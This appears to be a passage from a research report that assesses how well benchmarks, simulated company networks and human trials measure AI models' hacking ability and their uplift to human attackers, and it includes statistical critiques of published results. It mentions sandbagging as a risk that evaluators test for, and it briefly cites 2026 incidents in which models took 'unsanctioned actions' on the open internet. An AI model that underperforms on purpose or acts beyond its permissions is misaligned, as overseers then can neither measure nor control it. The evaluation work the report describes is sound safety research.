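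A benchmark agent also gets no human help when it is stuck, whereas an attacker could steer it, as the specialists did after the university contest. A model can also help an attacker in ways that never produce a flag, such as explaining an error message to a novice, translating a message into the victim's language or writing a persuasive request for a password. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* lists stolen passwords and phishing among the usual causes of real breaches. *Cybench* has no human victim to deceive, so skill at phishing cannot raise a model's score. Liu and colleagues do test persuasion, but as a separate risk, by measuring how much models change opinions.

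### When does a low score rule out a risk?

A low score can be stronger evidence than a high one because the exercise is easier than a real attack. If an agent fails when the target is known to be vulnerable, the goal is clear and mistakes have no consequences, it will probably also fail without those advantages. Success in the exercise doesn't show whether the agent could carry out a real attack.

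Suppose that, before testing, a model is equally likely to be capable or incapable of a certain real attack. Suppose also that 95 per cent of capable models would score high on a benchmark, as would 50 per cent of incapable ones.

- After a high score, the probability that it is capable rises from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66 per cent.
- After a low score, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 per cent.

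These invented figures assume thorough testing. If only 60 per cent of capable models scored high because of weak elicitation, and the other figure stayed the same, a low score would reduce the probability that a model is capable only to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or 44 per cent, which offers almost no reassurance.

In 2024, it was reasonable to infer from low *Cybench* scores that agents were unlikely to manage a long attack by themselves, because without guidance they solved only the challenges that people had solved fastest. Leading models now solve the whole set. A low score can still be informative about a weaker model, but testers need harder exercises for the leading ones, and those exercises may not be easier than the real attacks they represent.

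A low score can rule out a risk only if testers gave the model at least the tools, time and budget that an attacker could provide. The model must also not have refused tasks or deliberately performed badly ("sandbagging"), which Liu and colleagues test for separately. The exercises must cover the skills that the attack needs, and a broken test environment must not have caused the failures. Even then, the result rules out only attacks by the AI alone, because a person may be able to supply what the model lacks.

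The July 2025 edition of the Shanghai report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, concluded that no model it had evaluated crossed the "yellow line", or early-warning threshold, for cyber offence. The report considers models below that line, in its green zone, suitable for routine release with continued monitoring. Both of its cyber tests measured what models could do by themselves, so the results could support a conclusion about autonomous attacks but could not show that the models would be of little help to a human attacker.

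### *Cybench* as a stand-in for uplift

In the 2026 edition, Liu and colleagues do distinguish two risks, "autonomy" (attacks that an AI carries out itself) and "uplift" (help to human attackers). They test autonomy with PACEbench and uplift with *Cybench*, and claim that CTF challenges allow a "precise measurement" of what a user gains. But the *Cybench* agents worked alone, and the report describes no comparison between people with a model and people without one. Liu and colleagues measured A, the success rate of the AI alone, and treated it as a measure of HA − H, the improvement in people's success rate.

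There is a reasonable case for this shortcut. CTF challenges test skills that attackers need, such as finding a weakness in a website, and a person who lacks a skill could leave that step to the model. If a novice would succeed only 2 per cent of the time without AI and the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time, handing over the task would give an uplift of 58 percentage points. For complete beginners, A could be close to the minimum uplift. Benchmarks could also be a cheap first check on which models need a trial.

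The argument depends on H being close to zero. *Cybench* does not show that it is, and for professionals it is unlikely to be. The argument also depends on people handing the task over to the AI effectively, which many participants in the university contest failed to do.

The shortcut can also underestimate uplift. Liu and colleagues found that agents tended to solve a *Cybench* challenge on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors. A person who noticed the error might turn a failed run into a success, so the score for a person with AI (HA) would be higher than the score for AI alone (A). Only a test with people can show how often this happens. *Cybench* scores also stop rising once a model solves every challenge, even if a later version is much easier for a novice to use.

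## Do simulated company networks come closer to real attacks?

A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. Ranges come closer to real attacks than separate challenges do, because the agent must move from machine to machine until it reaches a goal. But they still leave out a large part of a real attack. In the best-documented ranges, which AISI built, no security team tries to stop the agent.

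### From separate skills to a chain of steps

A CTF challenge usually has one target and ends with one flag. In a range, the agent has to find out what is on the network, break into more machines and collect login details for others. Each phase depends on earlier ones, so overlooking a password early on can leave the agent stuck hours later. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that even its expert-level CTF challenges test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks require dozens of steps across several machines and take experts hours, days or weeks.

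Because of this dependence, finishing the attack is much harder than passing any one step. If an agent had one try at each of 32 steps and a 95 per cent chance of passing each, it would have about a 19 per cent chance of finishing (0.95^32). With a 90 per cent chance at each step, it would have about a 3 per cent chance. These figures are only illustrative, because agents in a range can usually try again, but they help to explain why a model can do well on separate challenges and still rarely finish a range. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved about seven in ten of AISI's expert-level challenges but finished a 32-step range in three of ten attempts.

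Testers can also count how many steps an agent completes. An agent that fails at step 25 gets credit for the 24 before it, whereas in most CTF scoring it would get nothing. This makes partial help to a human attacker easier to see. But the count doesn't measure skills needed only for later steps, because an agent stuck at step 5 never attempts step 6. In Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's industrial range, for example, the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI could not tell whether it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

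### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network in which the agent tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and gives the agent a standard scaffold with Kali Linux and some extra security tools. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work as the run goes on. The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in a factory or power station.

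*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On The Last Ones, with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (the oldest model) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (the newest) completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

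The best single run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The other ten steps would therefore take the expert an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the steps the agent completed, so a step count can make an agent look closer to finishing the attack than it is. The human times are uncertain, since AISI's later posts put the whole attack at 20 hours.

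Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In May 2026, CyberScoop reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

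Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as three successes versus six would appear by chance more than a third of the time. AISI could run more attempts, but each one is long and uses many tokens.

AISI also published the full attack routes for its ranges. The blogger thinkingaides, in *Security Jujitsu*, praises this openness and notes that AISI knew it would shorten the ranges' useful life. The training data of a model trained after publication may include these routes, as it may include published solutions to old CTF challenges.

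### What more tokens buy

The AISI paper found that performance increased "log-linearly" with the token budget. This means that each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps:

steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens),

where b is the number of steps gained from a tenfold increase, and a sets the starting level. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the gains had not levelled off at the highest budget.

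For Opus 4.6, a gain of 59 per cent would mean going from 9.8 steps to about 15.6, close to the 16 that AISI later reported, so b would be about six. If the same line continued, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 50 billion tokens to finish all 32 steps, or 500 times the largest budget in the tests. This is only a rough guide because the steps are not equally hard. But it suggests that getting Opus 4.6 to finish the attack just by raising the budget would have been very expensive, whereas Mythos Preview sometimes finished it within 100 million tokens.

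A bigger budget matters for who could use these systems, because an attacker needs no particular skill to pay for more tokens. But the model must be good enough to use them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes a chart of AISI's results in which GPT-4o levels off early, while the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens.

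AISI kept its scaffold simple and gave the agents no tools built specifically for the range. According to thinkingaides, AISI did this deliberately because unsophisticated attackers would use models in much the same way. A skilled team could probably build a better scaffold, so the results are a lower bound on what the models could do.

### Zero Energy, a range without a planned route

As in CTF challenges, the designers of both ranges deliberately included a route to the goal. This is a weakness, because a persistent agent can be sure there is something to find. For its next test, AISI tried to build a network without such a route. The aim was to see whether models could discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

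The result was Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, administration and research. According to Help Net Security, its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection software on individual machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, at second hand, that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal.

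The agents started on a machine with access to the network but no login details. AISI told them only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

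GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Jakarta Post writes that the model needed just over five hours, but Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* specifies, despite its headline, that this was the fastest run.

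| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Weakly defended company network | Industrial control system | Company network with stronger protections |
| Route planned by the designers | 32 steps | 7 steps | None |
| First model reported to finish | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 |
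| Successful runs at that time | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 |
| Security team | None | None | None |

AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. The models that solved it formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because an agent needs less original research when the designers have left a route for it to find.

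The jump from no successes to a perfect record probably exaggerates how much the models improved, because a moderate improvement at each step of an attack can greatly raise the chance of completing it. If an attack has ten hard steps, raising the chance of passing each one from 70 to 99 per cent raises the chance of finishing from about 3 to about 90 per cent. Success on a single range is therefore good evidence that a model can complete that attack, but a poor measure of how much better it is than another model.

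### What do the caveats change?

AISI lists many limits to the Zero Energy result, some of which may make the models look more capable than they are and others less. The most awkward is a router misconfiguration that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no login details.

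Because of the mistake, the test is not evidence that the models can break into such a network from outside. The mistake matters much less for the finding that they can take control once inside. If GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same network, it had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to correct the mistake and to test agents starting outside and inside the network separately, which would also show which phase stops them.

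Other conditions also made the attack easier. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that isolates stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside a simulated network. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Either could have helped the models, but measuring how much would require repeating the test with the protections on and the updates installed.

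The network's small size and simple structure could have made it easier or harder to attack. It had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on to manage logins and security. It also had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that give attackers a way into many companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks.

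AISI also tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. This limitation may soon matter less. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects models with openly available weights to become comparably skilled during 2027, because AISI's work suggests they lag the leading models by four to six months. Anyone can run such a model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it.

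Whether to allow internet access is harder to settle. AISI switched it off for every Zero Energy run, which removes a resource that real attackers have. But realistic tests can affect outside systems, as incidents in 2026 showed when models took what the NCSC called "unsanctioned actions" on the open internet.

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. That is a reasonable description of what the models can do on this network, but it doesn't extend to real companies, where other obstacles could lower the success rate.

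AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the uplift on this network is unknown. A team of experts might have solved Zero Energy without AI, perhaps more slowly, in which case AI would only have saved them time and money. The result suggests that AI could help a novice much more, because the agent needed no guidance. But the novice would still need a model without safeguards and a way into a real network.

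In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Haigh calls for organisations to respond to the result. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks by themselves. The range does not measure that share, and his estimate also depends on what the NCSC knows about how badly many organisations protect themselves. He does not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

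### What would a security team change?

In The Last Ones, an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had software that could block some actions automatically, but nobody investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords while the agent was working. Haigh says attacks like these would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

Time would therefore matter much more with a security team present. Suppose, for illustration, that the team has a 5 per cent chance each hour of noticing the agent and shutting it out. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would then have a 0.95^15.4, or about 45 per cent, chance of escaping detection. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, the chance would be about 11 per cent. Both models succeeded in every attempt on the undefended network, but their chances on a defended one could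 be very different. A model could also avoid detection by working slowly and quietly, so the fastest agent would not necessarily be the most dangerous.

Experiments with active defenders are rare. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports the clearest result from 2026, from a test in which an automated defender closed connections and changed network rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the set-up. This supports the idea that results from undefended ranges are too high, but Alias Robotics is describing its own technology and has an interest in a good result. A defender that closes connections freely might also lock out a company's own staff, which would make it useless in practice.

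Adding human defenders would make a test more realistic but much more expensive. At the median time, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy add up to about 185 hours and cost about $2,000 in tokens. Paying one analyst an assumed $60 an hour to watch them all would add about $11,000, and a real security team has several people working in shifts. The defenders would also learn to recognise the agent's usual methods by the fifth run, so a fair comparison between models would need new teams or a different network each time. The simulated company would need staff too, or software that imitates them, because almost any activity looks suspicious on an otherwise empty network.

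Testers can score detection more cheaply afterwards, by recording every alert that an agent sets off and asking analysts who have not seen the attack when they would have stepped in. The agent never has to deal with a response, so this method cannot show whether it would recover from losing a machine or a password. Irregular instead measures evasion as a separate skill, the one skill in which GPT-6 Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. This small improvement is a reason to doubt that the models' advantage on Zero Energy would be as large against a security team.

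In April, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy included some of the planned defences but not real-time response. Until AISI or another independent tester adds that, the range results apply most directly to organisations where nobody is watching the network or where the response comes too late.

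## What have trials with human participants found?

Few researchers have measured uplift on hacking tasks. RAND's randomised trial, with results from May 2026, found little evidence that chatbots help people complete an attack from start to finish, although novices may have gained more than people with technical skills. A smaller experiment on reverse engineering also found that novices gained more. In a large hacking contest, AI seemed to help the strongest teams most, mainly by making them faster, but teams chose whether to use it.

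### Completing an attack from start to finish

In 2024, Meta ran an early test of Llama 3 405B, its largest language model at the time, with 62 employees (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each spent an hour attacking a practice system without a language model, then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty using Llama as a chatbot.

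The researchers divided an attack into phases: exploring the network, identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining more control of the machine. The non-experts completed 22 per cent more phases with Llama and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with Llama and saved less than two minutes on each. The changes in completed phases were not statistically significant for either group, so chance alone could plausibly explain them.

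The gain for non-experts was also small in absolute terms. A 22 per cent increase would take someone who completed two phases without Llama to about 2.4. No non-expert completed every phase in either hour. The time they saved was mostly in phases that would have been quick without Llama. Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to this group was marginal and inconsistent. They also warn that the study could detect only large effects, partly because participants may have learned from the first hour.

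AISI later commissioned a larger trial from RAND, a nonprofit research institute. Aguirre and colleagues ran it with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. They divided the participants into skill tiers, and the results distinguish novices from "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants had access to AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

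Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete attack. The tasks covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Sperisen and colleagues, who worked on the same project, participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. They could ask for advice or code but had to carry out the attack themselves.

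On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift estimates for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant across the skill tiers.

AI may still have made a difference on the easiest chain. If novices made up half of the participants, the standard error of an 18-point difference would be about 11 points, so the result would fit anything from no benefit to an uplift of nearly 40 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the larger gain for novices as "limited evidence".

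The failure on the harder chains is a firmer result, because uplift cannot exceed the success rate of people with AI. For example, if none of 78 people with AI had finished a chain, their true success rate would probably be below 4 per cent, and so would the uplift. But this limit applies only to the models and chat interface in the trial, since AI agents later solved the same challenges.

### Where in an attack does AI help?

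AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, while "execution" uplift would mean a boost throughout the attack. They think AI gave novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue.

Onboarding uplift could explain why AI seemed to help with the easiest chain but not the harder ones, because even substantial help at the start may hardly affect the completion rate when few people can finish the rest. In an invented example, half of novices get past the opening questions of an easy chain and 60 per cent of those complete the rest, so 30 per cent finish. If AI raises the share who get past the opening to 80 per cent and changes nothing else, 48 per cent finish, an uplift of 18 points. On a harder chain, where only 2 per cent of those who get past the opening can complete the rest, the same help raises the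 completion rate from 1 to 1.6 per cent.

It also matters whether novices gained skills or motivation. Volunteers in a trial may give up because they have little to gain from finishing, whereas a criminal who expects a large payment already has a reason to persist. If AI mainly kept volunteers from giving up, the trial could overstate the uplift for determined attackers. But early success with AI could still increase the number of attackers by motivating people who would otherwise have lost interest. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that companies prepare for more persistent attackers.

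AI may also have saved time. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. Because the figures cover only people who finished, they could understate the time saved if AI enabled some slower novices to finish.

The RAND trial shows on which questions people gained. An experiment on reverse engineering recorded participants' work in more detail, including which parts of a program they opened and what help they requested. Basque, Doria and colleagues presented it in *Decompiling the Synergy* at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), an academic conference, in February 2026. In the experiment, 24 novices and 24 experts spent a total of 109 hours on two programs written for the study, a server that encrypted its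 messages and a manager for encrypted files.

Each participant had AI help with one of the two programs, chosen at random, and worked on the other without it. They could read the code in a standard reverse-engineering tool but could not run the programs. The AI could summarise a function (a self-contained block of code), suggest clearer names, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions in a chat box. The study ran in 2024 and 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the default model.

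Participants wrote an explanation of how someone could obtain a flag, but did not have to capture it themselves. Two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The main measure was the "understanding rate", the score divided by the minutes spent.

With AI, novices scored 0.07 points per minute, up from 0.04 without it, an increase of about 98 per cent based on the unrounded rates. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.03), meaning that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time if AI had no effect. The experts' rate did not change significantly.

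In another passage, Basque and colleagues give the novices' rate without AI as 0.06 instead of 0.04, which would reduce the increase to about 17 per cent. The 0.06 is probably an average that includes the sessions with AI, because the scores reported beside it match the averages for all sessions. If so, 0.04 is the right figure for comparison.

Basque and colleagues overstate their result when they say that AI brought novices up to the experts' level. The two groups' rates no longer differed significantly, but with 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The measure also rewards speed over a complete solution. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate (0.10 points per minute) than someone who earns all 8 points in 100 minutes (0.08), but only the second person has worked out the whole attack. The experiment is therefore good evidence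 that AI helped novices understand code faster, but weak evidence that it helped them complete an attack.

The detailed records help explain why experts gained so little. AI seems to have changed where they spent their time without reducing the total. With AI, they were much faster at reading four functions that contained standard algorithms, such as a common method of encoding data, but they spent far longer on two functions with code specific to the program.

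The AI also misled some participants. When three of them asked it to look for vulnerabilities, it suggested a memory error that did not exist, and all three included the error in their explanations. They spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. People who used the vulnerability feature more tended to understand the program less, although this may be partly because people who were already stuck were more likely to try it.

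Participants did best when they asked for help as soon as they opened a function, as nine of the ten best performers with AI did. In Meta's study, one experienced participant similarly found Llama good at evaluating next steps but poor at identifying a specific exploit. The models of 2024 and 2025 seem to have been more useful for getting started than for the difficult work that followed.

### What happens when teams choose whether to use AI?

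Hacking contests have far more participants than trials, but the organisers rarely decide who uses AI. The largest comparison was in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges held in November 2025. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that directed AI agents with 958 human-only teams. The AI could act directly through tools under human supervision, so the contest was closer to how an attacker might use an agent than the RAND trial was.

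About 73 per cent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 per cent of the human-only teams. This gap doesn't measure uplift, because teams chose which group to join, and those able to connect an agent to a contest platform may already have been more skilled.

Hack The Box also reports that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. The company calculated this by dividing the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human teams' rate and averaging the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that almost nobody solved. For example, if 40 per cent of AI teams and 20 per cent of human teams solved one challenge, its ratio would be 2. If 2 per cent of AI teams and 0.2 per cent of human teams solved another, its ratio would be 10. The average ratio would be 6, although the AI teams would have solved only about twice as many challenges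 per team.

Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the report gives solve rates of 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without it, a ratio of only 1.7.

The IT Brief headline *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) is accurate only for speed. In the top 5 per cent, AI teams were about 4.1 times as fast as human-only teams, a larger advantage than they had overall. IT Brief reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable human-only teams and often got trapped in unproductive loops. AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell from 3.2 times overall to 1.69 times in the top 5 per cent.

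Sources differ on whether AI teams were faster than human teams. Hack The Box says that AI teams were 43 per cent faster across all teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security reports in *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* that they were marginally slower. One possible reason is that Hack The Box used median times, which a few very slow solutions affect much less than they would a mean.

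The larger problem is that Hack The Box defined the tiers by final rank. A moderately skilled team that reached the top 5 per cent because of its agent would count as elite, so the figures do not show how much AI helps people who were already highly skilled. The top tier was also small. If the company ranked the two groups separately, the tier included only six AI teams. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team, but this result is weak evidence of the typical benefit of AI.

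Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in how readers interpret the results. It sells cybersecurity training, and the report recommends that companies train staff in security and in using AI agents. This is a reason to judge the report's advice separately from its data, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

In a later Hack The Box contest, held for companies in 2026, teams could choose whether to use AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents, as did 33 of the top 100. That is 68 per cent of the top 25 and about 21 per cent of the next 75. Hack The Box acknowledges that this does not prove that agents improved the teams' results.

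Pogorelec points out that most of the teams that might have needed help did not bring agents. So even if AI helps weaker teams more when they use it, it could still leave them further behind because fewer of them use it. A randomised trial cannot detect this effect, since the researchers decide who gets AI.

Other recent studies compare different ways of using AI but have no group working without it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2025 student competition in which some teams directed a language model step by step, some let agents work alone, and some combined the two. Teams that used agents or the combined approach solved more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. The differences may partly reflect the teams' backgrounds. The scoring also gave creativity more weight than solved challenges and awarded a bonus for autonomous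 systems, so teams had goals besides capturing flags.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows a novice who learned to solve CTF challenges with an AI agent, and compares the novice's results with those of people who attempted a national contest. It reports that AI made it easier to get started, but a case study cannot show how much the novice would have learned without AI. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the best agent, ARTEMIS, placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The professionals worked without AI, so this study does not measure uplift either.

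### Does AI narrow the skill gap?

The four main studies differ on whether AI helps novices or experts more, partly because they measure different things. AI could increase the number of people who can carry out an attack if it helps novices more, but if it helps experts more, the main danger may be faster or more ambitious attacks by people who are already capable.

| Study | Participants | Who had AI? | Results for less skilled people | Results for more skilled people |
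|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 (Wan and colleagues) | 62 employees | Everyone, in the second hour | 22% more phases; not significant | 6% fewer phases; not significant |
| RAND, 2025–26 (Aguirre and colleagues) | 157 people | A random half | 18 points more likely to complete the easiest chain; finishers 2.2 times faster; generally not significant | 5 points more likely; finishers 1.4 times faster; generally not significant |
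| NDSS experiment, 2024–25 (Basque and colleagues) | 24 novices and 24 experts | Everyone, on one program chosen at random | About 98% more points per minute; significant | No significant change |
| NeuroGrid contest, 2025 (Hack The Box) | 1,078 teams | Teams that chose it | No separate solve-rate ratio; 3.2 times as high across all teams | In the top 5%, solve rate 1.69 times as high and about 4.1 times as fast |

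The skill gap on a task is the experts' success rate minus the novices' success rate. AI narrows the gap if novices' uplift is larger than experts'. On RAND's easiest chain, the estimated uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, which implies that the gap between them shrank by 13 points. That figure is even more uncertain than the two estimates because it combines their errors. If each estimate had a standard error of 11 points, the difference would have a standard error of about 16.

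The NDSS result has a similar weakness. Basque and colleagues found a significant gain for novices and no significant gain for experts, but this doesn't show that the two groups gained different amounts. To show that, they would need to test the difference between the two gains directly.

In NeuroGrid, the AI teams' advantage falls from 3.2 times overall to 1.69 times among the best teams, but a smaller ratio does not necessarily mean that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong teams. If a weak team goes from solving 5 per cent of challenges to 16 per cent, its rate is multiplied by 3.2 and it gains 11 percentage points. If a strong team goes from 40 to 68 per cent, its rate is multiplied by only 1.7, but it gains 28 points, so the gap between the two teams widens.

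Whether AI narrows the gap also depends on how hard the task is. Consider an AI that triples everyone's odds of success, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

- On an easy task, the novices' success rate rises from 40 to 67 per cent and the experts' rate from 80 to 92 per cent. The gap shrinks from 40 points to about 25.
- On a hard task, the novices' rate rises from 1 to 3 per cent and the experts' rate from 25 to 50 per cent. The gap grows from 24 points to 47.

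The same AI can therefore narrow the gap on easy attacks and widen it on hard ones. RAND's easiest chain was an easy attack in this sense, but its harder chains could not show whether AI widens the gap, because nearly all the technical participants failed them too. Meta's trial and the one by Basque and colleagues tested experts and found no significant benefit, but they used models from 2024 and tasks that took only an hour or two. None of the three trials tested whether AI helps skilled attackers with work at the limit of their ability.

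Chatbots probably narrowed the gap between novices and experts somewhat on the early and easier parts of an attack. Meta's and RAND's estimates both favour the less skilled group, although neither is conclusive, and the NDSS experiment found a significant gain in understanding. None of these results shows that chatbots enabled novices to do what experts can do.

A person's skill with AI may also matter. At the university contest that Tang and colleagues studied, 64 per cent of participants with little security knowledge but much AI experience achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85 per cent of those with little of either solved at most one challenge. This comparison may overstate the value of AI skill. The researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had solved with AI, so those with the most AI experience had also had the most practice at this kind of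 task.

Basque and colleagues found no link between earlier AI use and how quickly people understood a program. The interface may explain why this result differs from the university contest's. Their participants could request a summary from a menu, using a prompt the researchers had written, whereas the contestants mostly had to write their own prompts. If poor prompts were holding novices back, a better interface could narrow the skill gap without any improvement in the model.

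## What can go wrong in an uplift trial?

RAND and Meta found little significant uplift from chatbots, but a flawed trial can produce that result even when AI helps people a great deal. Other flaws can make AI look more helpful than it is. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people experienced in running uplift studies, in fields including biology and cybersecurity, and sorted the difficulties they described into nine challenges. Each challenge threatens one or two of the three kinds of validity.

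| Challenge | What can go wrong | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The task leaves out much of a real attack | Construct |
| Control conditions | The control group's tools are a poor match for life without the AI | Construct |
| Recruitment | Volunteers differ from attackers | External |
| AI literacy | Participants differ in how well they use AI | Internal, external |
| Intervention fidelity | The model changes during the trial | Construct, internal |
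| Interference | The control group uses AI, or learns from people who have it | Internal |
| Expectancy effects | People behave differently because they know they have AI | Internal, external |
| Documentation | The published account omits important details | External |
| Interpretation | Readers apply the result to other models or later dates | External |

### Does the task capture the help that matters?

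One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study worried that its practice environments might not be realistic: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Even a realistic task covers only some of the ways to attack. RAND's participants attacked computer systems, so their results don't show whether AI helps people trick an employee into giving away a password.

The scoring can also hide how much AI helps. A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that nearly everyone gets the lowest score, as on RAND's harder attack chains. Suppose a chain has 20 questions, and people answer an average of four without AI and nine with it. If nobody reaches the end, the completion rate is zero in both groups, so the measured uplift is also zero, even though AI more than doubled people's progress. The trial correctly shows that this AI did not enable these people to finish, but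 a person who gets halfway might finish with more time, a better model or a skilled partner.

Counting completed phases, as Wan and colleagues did at Meta, shows some of this partial help. But as in a cyber range, someone stuck on an early phase never attempts the later ones. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. In a hacking trial, researchers could give anyone who is stuck the password for the next phase. The researchers would learn more about each phase, but would no longer observe whether people can complete the whole attack by themselves.

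An easy task causes the opposite problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, to carry out a three-day procedure on bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Experts helped people who were stuck, and three of the five without AI completed the procedure within two attempts. AI could therefore raise the success rate by at most 40 percentage points.

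The best task is therefore one that few people can finish without AI but many can finish with it. Researchers cannot be sure which tasks those are until they run the trial. Using chains of different difficulty, as RAND did, makes it more likely that at least one will be suitable.

### What does the control group have?

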